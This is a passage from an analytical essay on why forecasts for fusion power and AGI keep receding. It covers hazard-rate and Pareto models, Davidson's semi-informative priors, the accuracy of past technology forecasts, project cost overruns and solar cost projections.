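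Researchers can't work out m, the number of new tasks revealed per task, from predicted dates alone. A planner who always underestimates the remaining time by a factor of k produces the same slippage as one whose work reveals 1 − 1/k new tasks per task. For example, the students' factor of 1.64 corresponds to an m of 0.39. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to look at the tasks.

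Many engineering teams already keep the records needed to estimate m, because they list open problems with the date each was added. Suppose a team begins a year with 200 open tasks, closes 120 and ends with 170. It must have added 90, so its m for the year is 90/120, or 0.75. At 120 tasks a year, the team would finish the 170 open tasks in 1.4 years, but if it keeps adding new ones at the same rate, the project will take 5.7 years. This estimate is very uncertain because the number of new tasks varies by chance. With 90 new tasks, m could plausibly be from 0.59 to 0.91, which puts the end between about 3.5 and 15 years away.

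Such a count is useful only if the tasks are similar in size or the team weights them by effort. Splitting one large task into ten small ones lengthens the list without revealing any new work. If a team does the easy tasks first, m will also rise later. Several years of records would show whether m is falling, which matters more for the date than its value in any one year.

The records should also show whether each missing task was newly discovered, was added because the goal changed, or was already known but left off the list. Only a few of the eleven fusion obstacles described earlier were new discoveries. If those eleven are typical, the true m for fusion is well below its slip rate, and better lists would have prevented much of the slippage.

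## When an unbiased forecast should recede

Even a forecaster whose plan includes all the necessary work may have to move the predicted date later repeatedly. Each year without fusion power is evidence about how hard fusion is, and an unbiased forecaster takes account of it. How fast the date should recede depends on what the forecaster believed at the start.

### The same chance every year

If a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, however long people have been working on it, its hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that it arrives in the next short interval, given that it has not arrived yet. *The Lindy effect* (Cook, 2012) gives radioactive atoms as an example. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next year than a new one, whereas a person's chance of dying rises with age.

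With a hazard rate of λ per year,

chance of no arrival after t years = e^(−λt), and expected remaining time = 1/λ.

The expected remaining time does not depend on t. If λ is 1 in 30, a forecaster should expect a wait of 30 years in 1955 and, if the technology has not arrived, another 30 years in 2026. The slip rate is exactly 1, as in the joke, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

The chance that such a technology would still not exist in 2026 is e^(−71/30), or about 9 per cent. A probability that low counts against a 1955 forecast of 30 years but does not refute it.

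A constant hazard is a generous reading of the fusion forecasts, though. An atom can decay at any moment, but a fusion plant takes years to build, so none could have opened in 1956. Forecasters also gave reasons for their dates. When Post's forecast for the 1980s failed, either one of his conditions had gone unmet or his reasoning was wrong, whereas a long wait for an atom to decay doesn't point to any such error.

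### An easy problem or a hard one

Forecasters rarely know the hazard rate. Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of 10 years, or hard, with an average wait of 50. The expected wait is 30 years. If 20 years pass without success, the problem is probably hard, because an easy one would have had only a 14 per cent chance of lasting that long and a hard one 67 per cent. The chance that it is hard is now

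0.67/(0.67 + 0.14) = 83 per cent,

and the expected wait is 0.83 × 50 + 0.17 × 10, or about 43 years.

| Years elapsed | Chance of no arrival so far | Chance that the problem is hard | Expected remaining time (years) | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 30 | year 30 |
| 10 | 59% | 69% | 38 | year 48 |
| 20 | 40% | 83% | 43 | year 63 |
| 40 | 23% | 96% | 48 | year 88 |

The expected date moves 33 years later in the first 20 years, a slip rate of about 1.7. That is faster than in the joke, even though the problem did not become harder and the forecaster did not make a mistake. At the start, the forecaster gave the technology a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Across many such problems, about 60 per cent of the technologies would arrive in that time, so the forecasts were calibrated. The dates recede only in the other 40 per cent of cases.

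### Remaining time that grows with elapsed time

In this example the expected wait can never exceed 50 years, because the forecaster was sure that the problem was no harder than that. Without such a limit, the wait can keep growing. Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, works this out for projects whose durations follow a Pareto distribution. If a project is still unfinished at time t₀, the chance that it will still be unfinished at a later time t is

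(t₀/t)^α,

and its expected remaining time is t₀/(α − 1). When α is 2, the expected remaining time equals the time already spent. A project that has run for 10 years should take another 10, and one that has run for 50 should take another 50. The expected date moves two years later every year.

Turchi heard the same thing in fusion briefings, where the reactor was always predicted to be as many years away as the research programme was old. He calls this a "self-similar problem", in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time", and that also describes a Pareto distribution fairly well. He thinks electric propulsion escaped the pattern because engineers could build and test new versions quickly, which gave their progress a time scale of its own. Fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to build and test that quickly.

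The resemblance does not show that the briefings were sound. If α was 2, a programme that had no reactor at age 10 had a (10/70)², or 2 per cent, chance of having none at age 70. The record is less improbable if the speakers meant the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The median remaining time equals the elapsed time when α is 1, and the chance is then 10/70, or 14 per cent. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the mean and the median cannot both equal the elapsed time, since the mean is infinite when α is 1. The speakers probably did not choose their dates by looking up the programme's age. Turchi suspects optimism and enthusiasm, and Cook remarks that nobody would believe an estimate made in this way.

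Ord explains how a Pareto pattern can arise even though nothing about the problem changes. He writes about how long things such as books and buildings last, but the same mathematics applies to how long a technology stays missing. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum K. Averaging the chance of no arrival over all these rates gives

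(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt),

which soon becomes close to 1/(Kt), a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1. The forecaster's hazard rate is then about 1/t. It is 1 in 20 a year after 20 years of failure and 1 in 70 after 70 years. The retreat continues only if the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, meaning that the technology might be almost impossible.

The forecast date can keep receding despite steady progress. If the true hazard rate rises in proportion to the time since work began, and only how fast it rises is uncertain, Ord's result gives an α of 2. The expected remaining time again grows to match the elapsed time, even though the annual chance of success keeps rising. The date stops receding if the hazard rate grows exponentially. The computing power used in AI has grown exponentially, but the annual chance of human-level AI may not have.

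Elapsed time alone is also very weak evidence. Ord describes a method from the physicist Richard Gott, which assumes we are observing something at a random moment in its life. There is then a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its age so far. For the 71 years without fusion power since 1955, the method gives a remaining wait of about 2 to 2,800 years. Ord and Cook both say anything else we know about the case should change the estimate.

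### The hope function

The date recedes more slowly if the forecaster expects the technology to arrive within a limited period or else probably not at all. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied this situation in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, using a puzzle about a lost letter. The letter has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in each drawer. Someone opens the drawers one by one without finding it.

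| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 78% | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 67% | 1 in 6 |
| 7 | 33% | 1 in 3 |

This is easiest to see with two extra, locked drawers that stand for everywhere else the letter could be. At first the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten drawers. After seven turn out to be empty, three are left, and only one of them can be opened. The chance of finding the letter on the next try has risen from 1/10 to 1/3, while the chance of finding it at all has fallen from 8/10 to 1/3.

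Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this puzzle and a similar one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next try rises, and none got a full set of numbers right. In about two-thirds of the answers, students assumed that one of the two chances stayed the same. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" In a later test, 18 of 54 students solved a version with the two locked drawers drawn in, but none of them could then solve the bus puzzle.

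*Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many forecasting problems have this form. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 gives fusion power an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, spread evenly over the eight decades, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving later or never. If it has not arrived by 2020, an enthusiast can correctly say that its chance of arriving in the next decade has risen from 10 per cent to 33, and a sceptic can correctly say that its chance of arriving by 2030 has fallen from 80 per cent to 33.

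The forecaster's median date also slips. In 1950 the median is 2000, because half of the ten equal chances lie before then. In 1990 six chances remain and the median is 2020, so the date has slipped 20 years over 40 years.

| What the forecaster believes at the start | Slip rate while nothing arrives |
|---|---|
| an equal chance in each of eight decades, or else later or never | 0.5 (median date) |
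| the same chance every year | 1 |
| an easy problem or a hard one | 1.7 over the first 20 years, then falling towards 1 |
| Pareto distribution with α = 2 | 2 |

These rates cover nearly the whole range reported for fusion, from about 0.4 for some of the remarks Takeda and colleagues collected to 2 for Turchi's briefings. A slip rate alone therefore cannot show whether forecasters were biased.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

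An unbiased forecaster's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they might make tomorrow. If someone gives fusion a 40 per cent chance by 2050 but expects, on average, to give it 30 per cent next year, they already have a reason to say 30 per cent. The mathematical name for this property is a martingale (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*).

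The average has to include the cases in which the technology arrives. In the easy-or-hard example, there is a 59.7 per cent chance of arrival within 20 years, and these arrivals come in year 7.6 on average. There is a 40.3 per cent chance that nothing has arrived and the expected date has moved to year 63.3. Together,

0.597 × 7.6 + 0.403 × 63.3 = 30,

which is the original forecast. The forecaster could have said in advance, "If nothing has arrived by year 20, I will expect it in year 63." But they could not have expected their date to slip on average without moving it at once.

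An unbiased forecaster can still be almost certain that the predicted date will slip a little. If a technology has a constant 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year, there is a 97 per cent chance that next year's forecast will be one year later than this year's. The 3 per cent chance that the technology arrives almost 30 years early balances this exactly.

The rule applies to probabilities and expected dates, but not exactly to medians. With the same constant hazard, the median date moves later by about 0.3 years per year on average, even when the average includes cases where the technology arrives. AI surveys usually report medians, so a small drift in their dates would not indicate bias. Asking for the probability of arrival by a fixed year avoids this problem.

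ITER broke the rule by keeping its official first-plasma date at 2025 for more than three years after its managers said they could not meet it.

### Testing many forecasts at once

Economists have used the rule to look for bias in other fields. If forecasters use all the information they have, one revision should not help anyone predict the next. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), Nordhaus tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, forecasters who had revised in one direction tended to revise in the same direction again. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and concluded that forecasters absorbed news slowly. Fusion dates could slip for the same reason. A planner who learns of a four-year delay may add one year at each of the next four reviews.

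But the test would mislead researchers who applied it directly to fusion dates. Forecasts of next year's oil price end on a known day, whatever the price is, whereas a series of fusion forecasts ends only when fusion arrives. Until then, if fusion has the same chance of arriving each year, even a perfect forecaster will move the date later every year, and researchers could predict each revision from the one before.

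Augenblick and Rabin's test uses yes-or-no questions. If p is the forecaster's probability, they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 per cent, and movement by the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. For example, someone about to see two coin tosses gives two heads a 25 per cent chance, so the uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16, and falls to zero once the result is known. If the first toss is heads and the second tails, the probability goes from 25 per cent to 50 and then to zero, a movement of 5/16. If the first is tails, the probability drops straight to zero, a movement of 1/16. The average movement over the four possible results is 3/16.

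They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20 per cent more than they should have. Nordhaus found nearly the opposite, that forecasters changed their minds too slowly, so neither fault is universal.

A single forecast can fail the test only if it swings wildly. If it starts at 50 per cent, its movement would have to exceed 2.69 before the test rejected rationality with 95 per cent confidence. A drop from 50 per cent to zero is a movement of only 0.25. Forecasts that give only an expected value, such as a date, are even harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person, because an outsider does not know how widely the possible outcomes were spread. Kokotajlo's dates for AI moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, but those changes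 alone do not show that he was updating badly.

The outcome for one technology cannot settle whether a forecast was biased either. If fusion arrives in 2045, that will show that Bhabha's date was wrong, but not whether he gave a sensible probability to fusion being that hard.

### Technologies that drop out of the jokes

Even unbiased forecasts look biased if, as in the joke, we count only the technologies that haven't arrived. Suppose researchers begin work on 100 technologies like the one in the easy-or-hard example. After 20 years, about 60 have arrived, mostly well before the expected date, and people forget that anyone expected them later. The expected dates of the other 40 have slipped by 33 years each. Someone who studied only those 40 would find strong evidence of bias, although the average date for all 100 has not moved.

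This also weakens the evidence from fusion's long delay. A technology with a constant hazard of 1 in 30 has a 9 per cent chance of being absent after 71 years. But if there were ten such technologies in 1955, the chance that at least one would still be missing in 2026 is

1 − 0.906¹⁰ = 63 per cent.

Even if all ten forecasts had been unbiased, at least one technology would probably have been late enough to joke about. But this selection effect doesn't show that fusion's forecasters were unbiased. The omissions in their plans are separate evidence of bias, and would be even if fusion had arrived early.

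### Semi-informative priors for AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson used the same kind of reasoning to estimate when AGI will arrive. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when the field began, who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived.

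He began with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a trial has failed n times and we know nothing else, the chance that it succeeds next time is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed trial gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year. The chance of failure in all of the following 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80 per cent,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 per cent. Davidson rejected this figure because Laplace's rule also implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in its first year and a 91 per cent chance in its first ten.

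He therefore chose a lower chance, 1/N, for the first year. With his preferred settings, the chance after n failed years is 1/(N + n). He looked at four reference classes to choose N.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field tries to build | above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | most informative |
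| Ambitious technologies that researchers were working on in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The best data are for the conjectures, but solving one is not much like building AGI. In the most relevant class, Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list omits failures, the reverse of the selection in the joke, and his cautious estimate tries to allow for this. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

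With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance for the next year had fallen only to 1/364 by the end of 2020. Sixty-four years of failure were weak evidence against AGI, because someone who had expected a long wait should not have been surprised. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent. The forecast still recedes quickly, because the median wait in this version is N + n − 1 years. It rose from 299 years in 1956 to 363 years in 2020, a slip rate of 2.

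Davidson also counted trials by growth in researcher-years and by growth in computing power. He expected both to grow so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many trials, which raised the central estimate to 8 per cent using researcher-years and 15 per cent using computing power. He then combined the three versions and put an initial weight of 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100.

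Some readers objected to the idea of a trial. In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to the method from Epoch AI, one wrote that AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson has a reasonable answer to part of this objection. He can choose the first-year chance so that it implies, say, a 25 per cent chance of success within 100 years, and dividing the work into months instead of years then hardly changes the result. But the 25 per cent is still a judgement, and he says his figures could reasonably be off by a factor of three or more.

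A comment on the *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that the report's method gives dates that are too late. If the number of people interested in AI forecasts grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a typical person who asks when AGI will arrive should expect it soon. This argument depends on the growth continuing until then. Interest also grew fast during the AI boom of the early 1980s, and anyone who reasoned this way at the time would have been wrong.

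More seriously, as Davidson acknowledges, the method leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Researchers who used such evidence have since given much earlier dates, such as the 2042 median for HLMI in the December 2024 survey, even though HLMI also includes physical work.

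## How forecasts for other technologies and large projects turned out

Forecasts for older technologies are easier to judge than forecasts for fusion, because many of those technologies have arrived. Some came later than forecasters predicted and others earlier. By contrast, nearly all large projects run late or over budget.

### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and it came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the predictions had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

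The best-rated predictions included business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright argues that forecasters did better on computers because these had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so there was a steady trend to extend.

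The only errors this test can detect are innovations that arrived later than predicted. A prediction failed if the innovation had not appeared by 2000, but one that came true in 1970 counted as a success. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked more broadly at the direction of the errors and found that the Hudson Institute had expected too much change in materials, transport, medicine and everyday life. Electronics was the only field in which a forecaster of the time would have expected too little.

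Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their main list of a hundred innovations. They followed it with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That range extends to odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier than that. This counts against a weaker reading of their claim, which Muehlhauser (2016) considers in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* because some of the predictions were so radical.

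*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so forecasters would not have done better just by being more sceptical of change.

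### Forecasts with dates

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared a large set of technology forecasts with the dates when the events happened. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. The forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it.

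One of the researchers then ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy and natural resources, and all looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins could establish the outcome of 435 and analysed 423 of them using the same 30 per cent rule, and 36 per cent succeeded overall.

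The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. A negative error means that events came earlier than predicted.

| Forecasting method | Success rate | Events that happened | Average error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 49% | 52 of 78 | +0.6 |
| Extending trends by judgement | 42% | 25 of 36 | −0.4 |
| Computer and economic models | 38% | 63 of 107 | −1.4 |
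| Scenarios and games | 31% | 64 of 128 | −0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 17% | 19 of 58 | −6.3 |

Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. Across all the forecasting methods, the events that happened came on average one year earlier than predicted. Fusion forecasts, by contrast, have tended to be too early.

But this average covers only events that happened. Nearly 190 of the 423 had not, so Mullins could not give them an error in years. Some of these could never count as late, such as a forecast of economic growth in a particular decade. Others were technologies that might still arrive, and the error grows with each year they don't. Mullins also removed 12 forecasts whose errors exceeded 23 years. If all 12 events came late, as her description suggests, including them would change the average from a year early to slightly late.

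The expert forecasts came almost entirely from one 1964 study by RAND, the American research institute. Two-thirds of the events that its experts predicted had not happened, while those that did happen came about six years earlier than predicted on average. The experts therefore seem too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on which of these two groups is counted.

Some technologies may also have seemed to arrive early only because their forecasts were misunderstood. RAND's experts predicted that soldiers would use a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. When a predicted technology seemed to exist already, Mullins's researchers assumed they had probably misread the forecast.

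Mullins's finding that extending a numerical trend beat asking experts is better supported than her claim that every method beat random guessing. She estimated that guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but expert opinion succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. Expert opinion still passed her test because the test could reject a method only if it did significantly worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that it did.

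Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for ten years ahead. Both studies used a scoring rule that favours longer forecasts, allowing three years either side at ten years and nine years either side at thirty, so the rule can't explain the disagreement. The choice of documents may matter more, since two NASA reports supplied 34 of Mullins's 152 successes.

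### Military technology

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports much better results. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, made in the 1990s by five authors, one of whom had written a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A tested prototype counted, even if no army had adopted it. The average score was 0.76.

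Scores varied by kind of technology, as they had for Kahn and Wiener's list. Predictions about sensors, communications, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that hit targets in direct view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, had the lowest average, 0.50.

Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 76 per cent and the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts could come from the scoring. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020. They would count a forecast of a robot scout as correct even if the scout appeared in 2005, but the same forecast would fail a test that required the scout to arrive close to its predicted date. Their method can therefore detect late arrivals, but it can detect early ones only for the few predictions that something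 would not exist, such as one that aircraft and ground vehicles would have no laser weapons by 2020.

The study has other weaknesses. Its assessors worked for the same army as Kott and Perconti and judged the forecasts two years before their target date. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, which makes the test harsher, but they did not count important technologies that all five forecasters had missed. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) gives the same figure, "76% or better", five years after the target date.

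### Why the scores disagree

Two careful people can score the same forecaster very differently. Ray Kurzweil is often said to have been right 86 per cent of the time, but Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the list behind that claim and put the figure at 7 per cent. Luu also scored other people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and none did well. The physicist Michio Kaku, for example, got 3 per cent. Luu found better records among people who knew one field in depth, but he chose those people from memory, so the comparison is not a fair one.

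One of Kurzweil's dates slipped in much the same way as fusion's. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could in effect live indefinitely. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, which is 18 years of slippage in 15 years, a slip rate of 1.2.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky gives a more favourable view of futurists. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Of the predictions for at least 30 years ahead that the scorers could clearly mark right or wrong, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. If ambiguous predictions are counted as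 wrong, the figures fall to 35, 40 and 28 per cent.

Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable for casual predictions, especially Asimov's, which were detailed and not obvious at the time. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb filled in a typical one for each author, which makes the scores weak evidence of how early or late the writers were. In one failed prediction, from 1960, Clarke imagined that factories would use cheap power from fusion reactors to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century.

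Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that studies of how past forecasts turned out teach us little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program qualifies. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over, but one of the two sources that researchers found counted only those aged 15 and over. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few expected anyone to check their predictions.

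A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Anyone can score 100 per cent by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion for the next ten years, so the rates of 14, 36, 45 and 76 per cent do not show which forecasters were better. But Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Kott and Perconti all found that people forecast computing and information technology better than most other technologies. Fusion machines are among the physical technologies that people forecast badly, while AI is partly an information technology with measurable trends.

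### Projects that run late

A project's date usually comes from the people doing the work, unlike a prediction about what the world will invent. In 1981 Edward Merrow, Kenneth Phillips and Christopher Myers of RAND studied 44 plants for processing chemicals, oil and minerals, many of which used technology that nobody had tried commercially. The companies' early estimates were usually lower than the final costs, and many plants produced less after start-up than their designers had promised.

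Two factors predicted most of the cost growth: the share of the plant's cost spent on unproven technology, and how well the engineers had defined the project, including the site and the detailed design, when they made the estimate. In RAND's formula for the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, each percentage point of unproven technology lowers the ratio by 0.003, and each step towards a vaguer project lowers it by about 0.064.

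Suppose a conventional, well-defined plant would cost exactly what its engineers estimated, a ratio of 1. If half its cost went on unproven technology and its definition was four steps worse, the ratio would be

1 − 50 × 0.003 − 4 × 0.064 = 0.59,

and the plant would cost 1.7 times the estimate. Inflation, strikes and bad weather explained much less, although companies often blamed them. The formula does come from the same few plants that it explains, and it predicts costs, not dates.

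Greg Dubos, Joseph Saleh and Robert Braun found a similar pattern in schedules. In 2008 they examined 28 NASA programmes using the agency's scale of technological readiness, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for equipment proven in flight. Programmes that started with more mature technology had shorter delays relative to their planned schedules. The average delay was most of the planned schedule for programmes that started around level 4, with parts that worked only in a laboratory, and about a tenth of it for those that started at level 8. These averages are rough because few of the 28 programmes started at any one level.

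In 2006, Todd Little tested whether estimates improve as a project advances, using more than a hundred software projects at his employer, Landmark Graphics. For each update to a project's finish date, he compared the time the team expected the remaining work to take with the time it took. Most estimates were too short, and the relative error hardly shrank as projects went on. If a project took twice as long as the team expected at the start, the work left near the end typically also took about twice as long as expected.

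A constant relative error of that size makes the finish date slip by half a year every year. The errors in months still shrink, because less work remains. Landmark's managers may also have treated the estimates as targets, in which case the teams never expected to meet all of them. All the data came from one company.

The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has the largest collection of project outcomes. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects from over a hundred countries. Only 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. The table gives cost overruns, adjusted for inflation and measured from the budget on which the decision to build was based.

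| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The average overrun does not show how widely the risks differ. Most information technology projects stay below a 50 per cent cost overrun, but the 18 per cent that exceed it cost on average more than five times their budget. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the low overruns of solar and wind projects to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders get better with practice and a fault in one panel does not stop the others. A nuclear plant is closer to a single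 large object that must work as a whole.

Flyvbjerg's team included the projects for which it could obtain figures, so the database is not a random sample. Even so, if forecasts erred in both directions, only an extremely odd selection of projects would produce these results.

### Error or deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg has argued that many planners know their estimates are too low. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published a study of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten projects and were 28 per cent higher on average, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They reasoned that if the mistakes were honest, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the errors would shrink with experience. They concluded that "lying" explained the pattern best. A low estimate helps a project win approval, and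 by the time the true cost emerges, stopping would waste what has already been spent.

In the 1980s the American planner Martin Wachs interviewed transport forecasters who told him their superiors had made them adjust their figures. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that the first budget for a public project is "really just a down payment".

But the pattern in the costs does not prove deceit. People can remain honestly optimistic despite experience, as the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments did. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in 2013 that choosing between projects based on their estimates also produces overruns. Suppose 200 possible railways would each really cost £100 million. Planners estimate half of them at £80 million and half at £120 million, so the estimates are right on average. If a government builds only the ones estimated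 at £80 million, all 100 will run 25 per cent over budget. The overruns would recur every decade even if the planners were honest and experienced.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 to measuring cost overruns from the estimate made when the decision to build was taken. Projects often gain stations, lanes or safety equipment before contracts are signed, so the early estimate and the final cost are for different projects. Overruns measured from the contract are much smaller. Flyvbjerg replied that people relied on the early estimate when they decided to build, so it is the right one for judging that decision. Both sides have a point, but they measure different things. An early estimate that leaves out likely additions can mislead voters even if nobody lied.

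Deliberately understating the time needed could explain some fusion dates, because a near date helps a laboratory or company raise money. It is a poor explanation for the dates AI researchers give in surveys, because a respondent gains almost nothing from one answer among more than a thousand.

### Solar panels and batteries

Energy forecasters were far too pessimistic about the cost of solar power. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large computer models that researchers use to plan for climate change. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none exceeded 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

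After ten years the difference is enormous. Costs that fall by 15 per cent a year drop to 0.85¹⁰, or 20 per cent of their starting level, whereas the average projection left them at 77 per cent. At 2.6 per cent a year, the fall that took one decade would have taken

ln(0.197)/ln(0.974) = 62 years.

A forecaster who used the average projection would have put the solar prices of 2020 in the early 2070s.

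Batteries for electric cars also turned out to be cheaper than expected. In 2015 Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson reviewed more than 80 estimates and found that the cost of battery packs had fallen by about 14 per cent a year since 2007. The leading manufacturers were already paying much less than earlier reports had suggested.

In 2021, Jing Meng and colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from interviews with experts. Others came from formulas such as Wright's law, by which each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, using only data available when the forecast was made. The formulas came closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included the outcome more often. But nearly all the forecasts, including those from the formulas, were too pessimistic.

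Even a good formula can give an inaccurate forecast, as solar power shows. Its cost has fallen by roughly 20 per cent with each doubling of capacity. The world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 700 in 2020, a little over four doublings, which implies a fall of about 60 per cent, but the cost fell by 80 per cent. A forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict the growth in capacity, which depended on German subsidies, Chinese factories and other factors that no cost formula includes.

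These two technologies are famous partly because they did so well, so they can't show how often experts are too pessimistic. They do show that forecasts for energy technology don't always slip. The forecasters had decades of cost data to extend, and they lost accuracy when they assumed the trend would soon slow. Fusion has no comparable data, because nobody has sold a fusion plant, let alone doubled production several times.

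### Flight and fission

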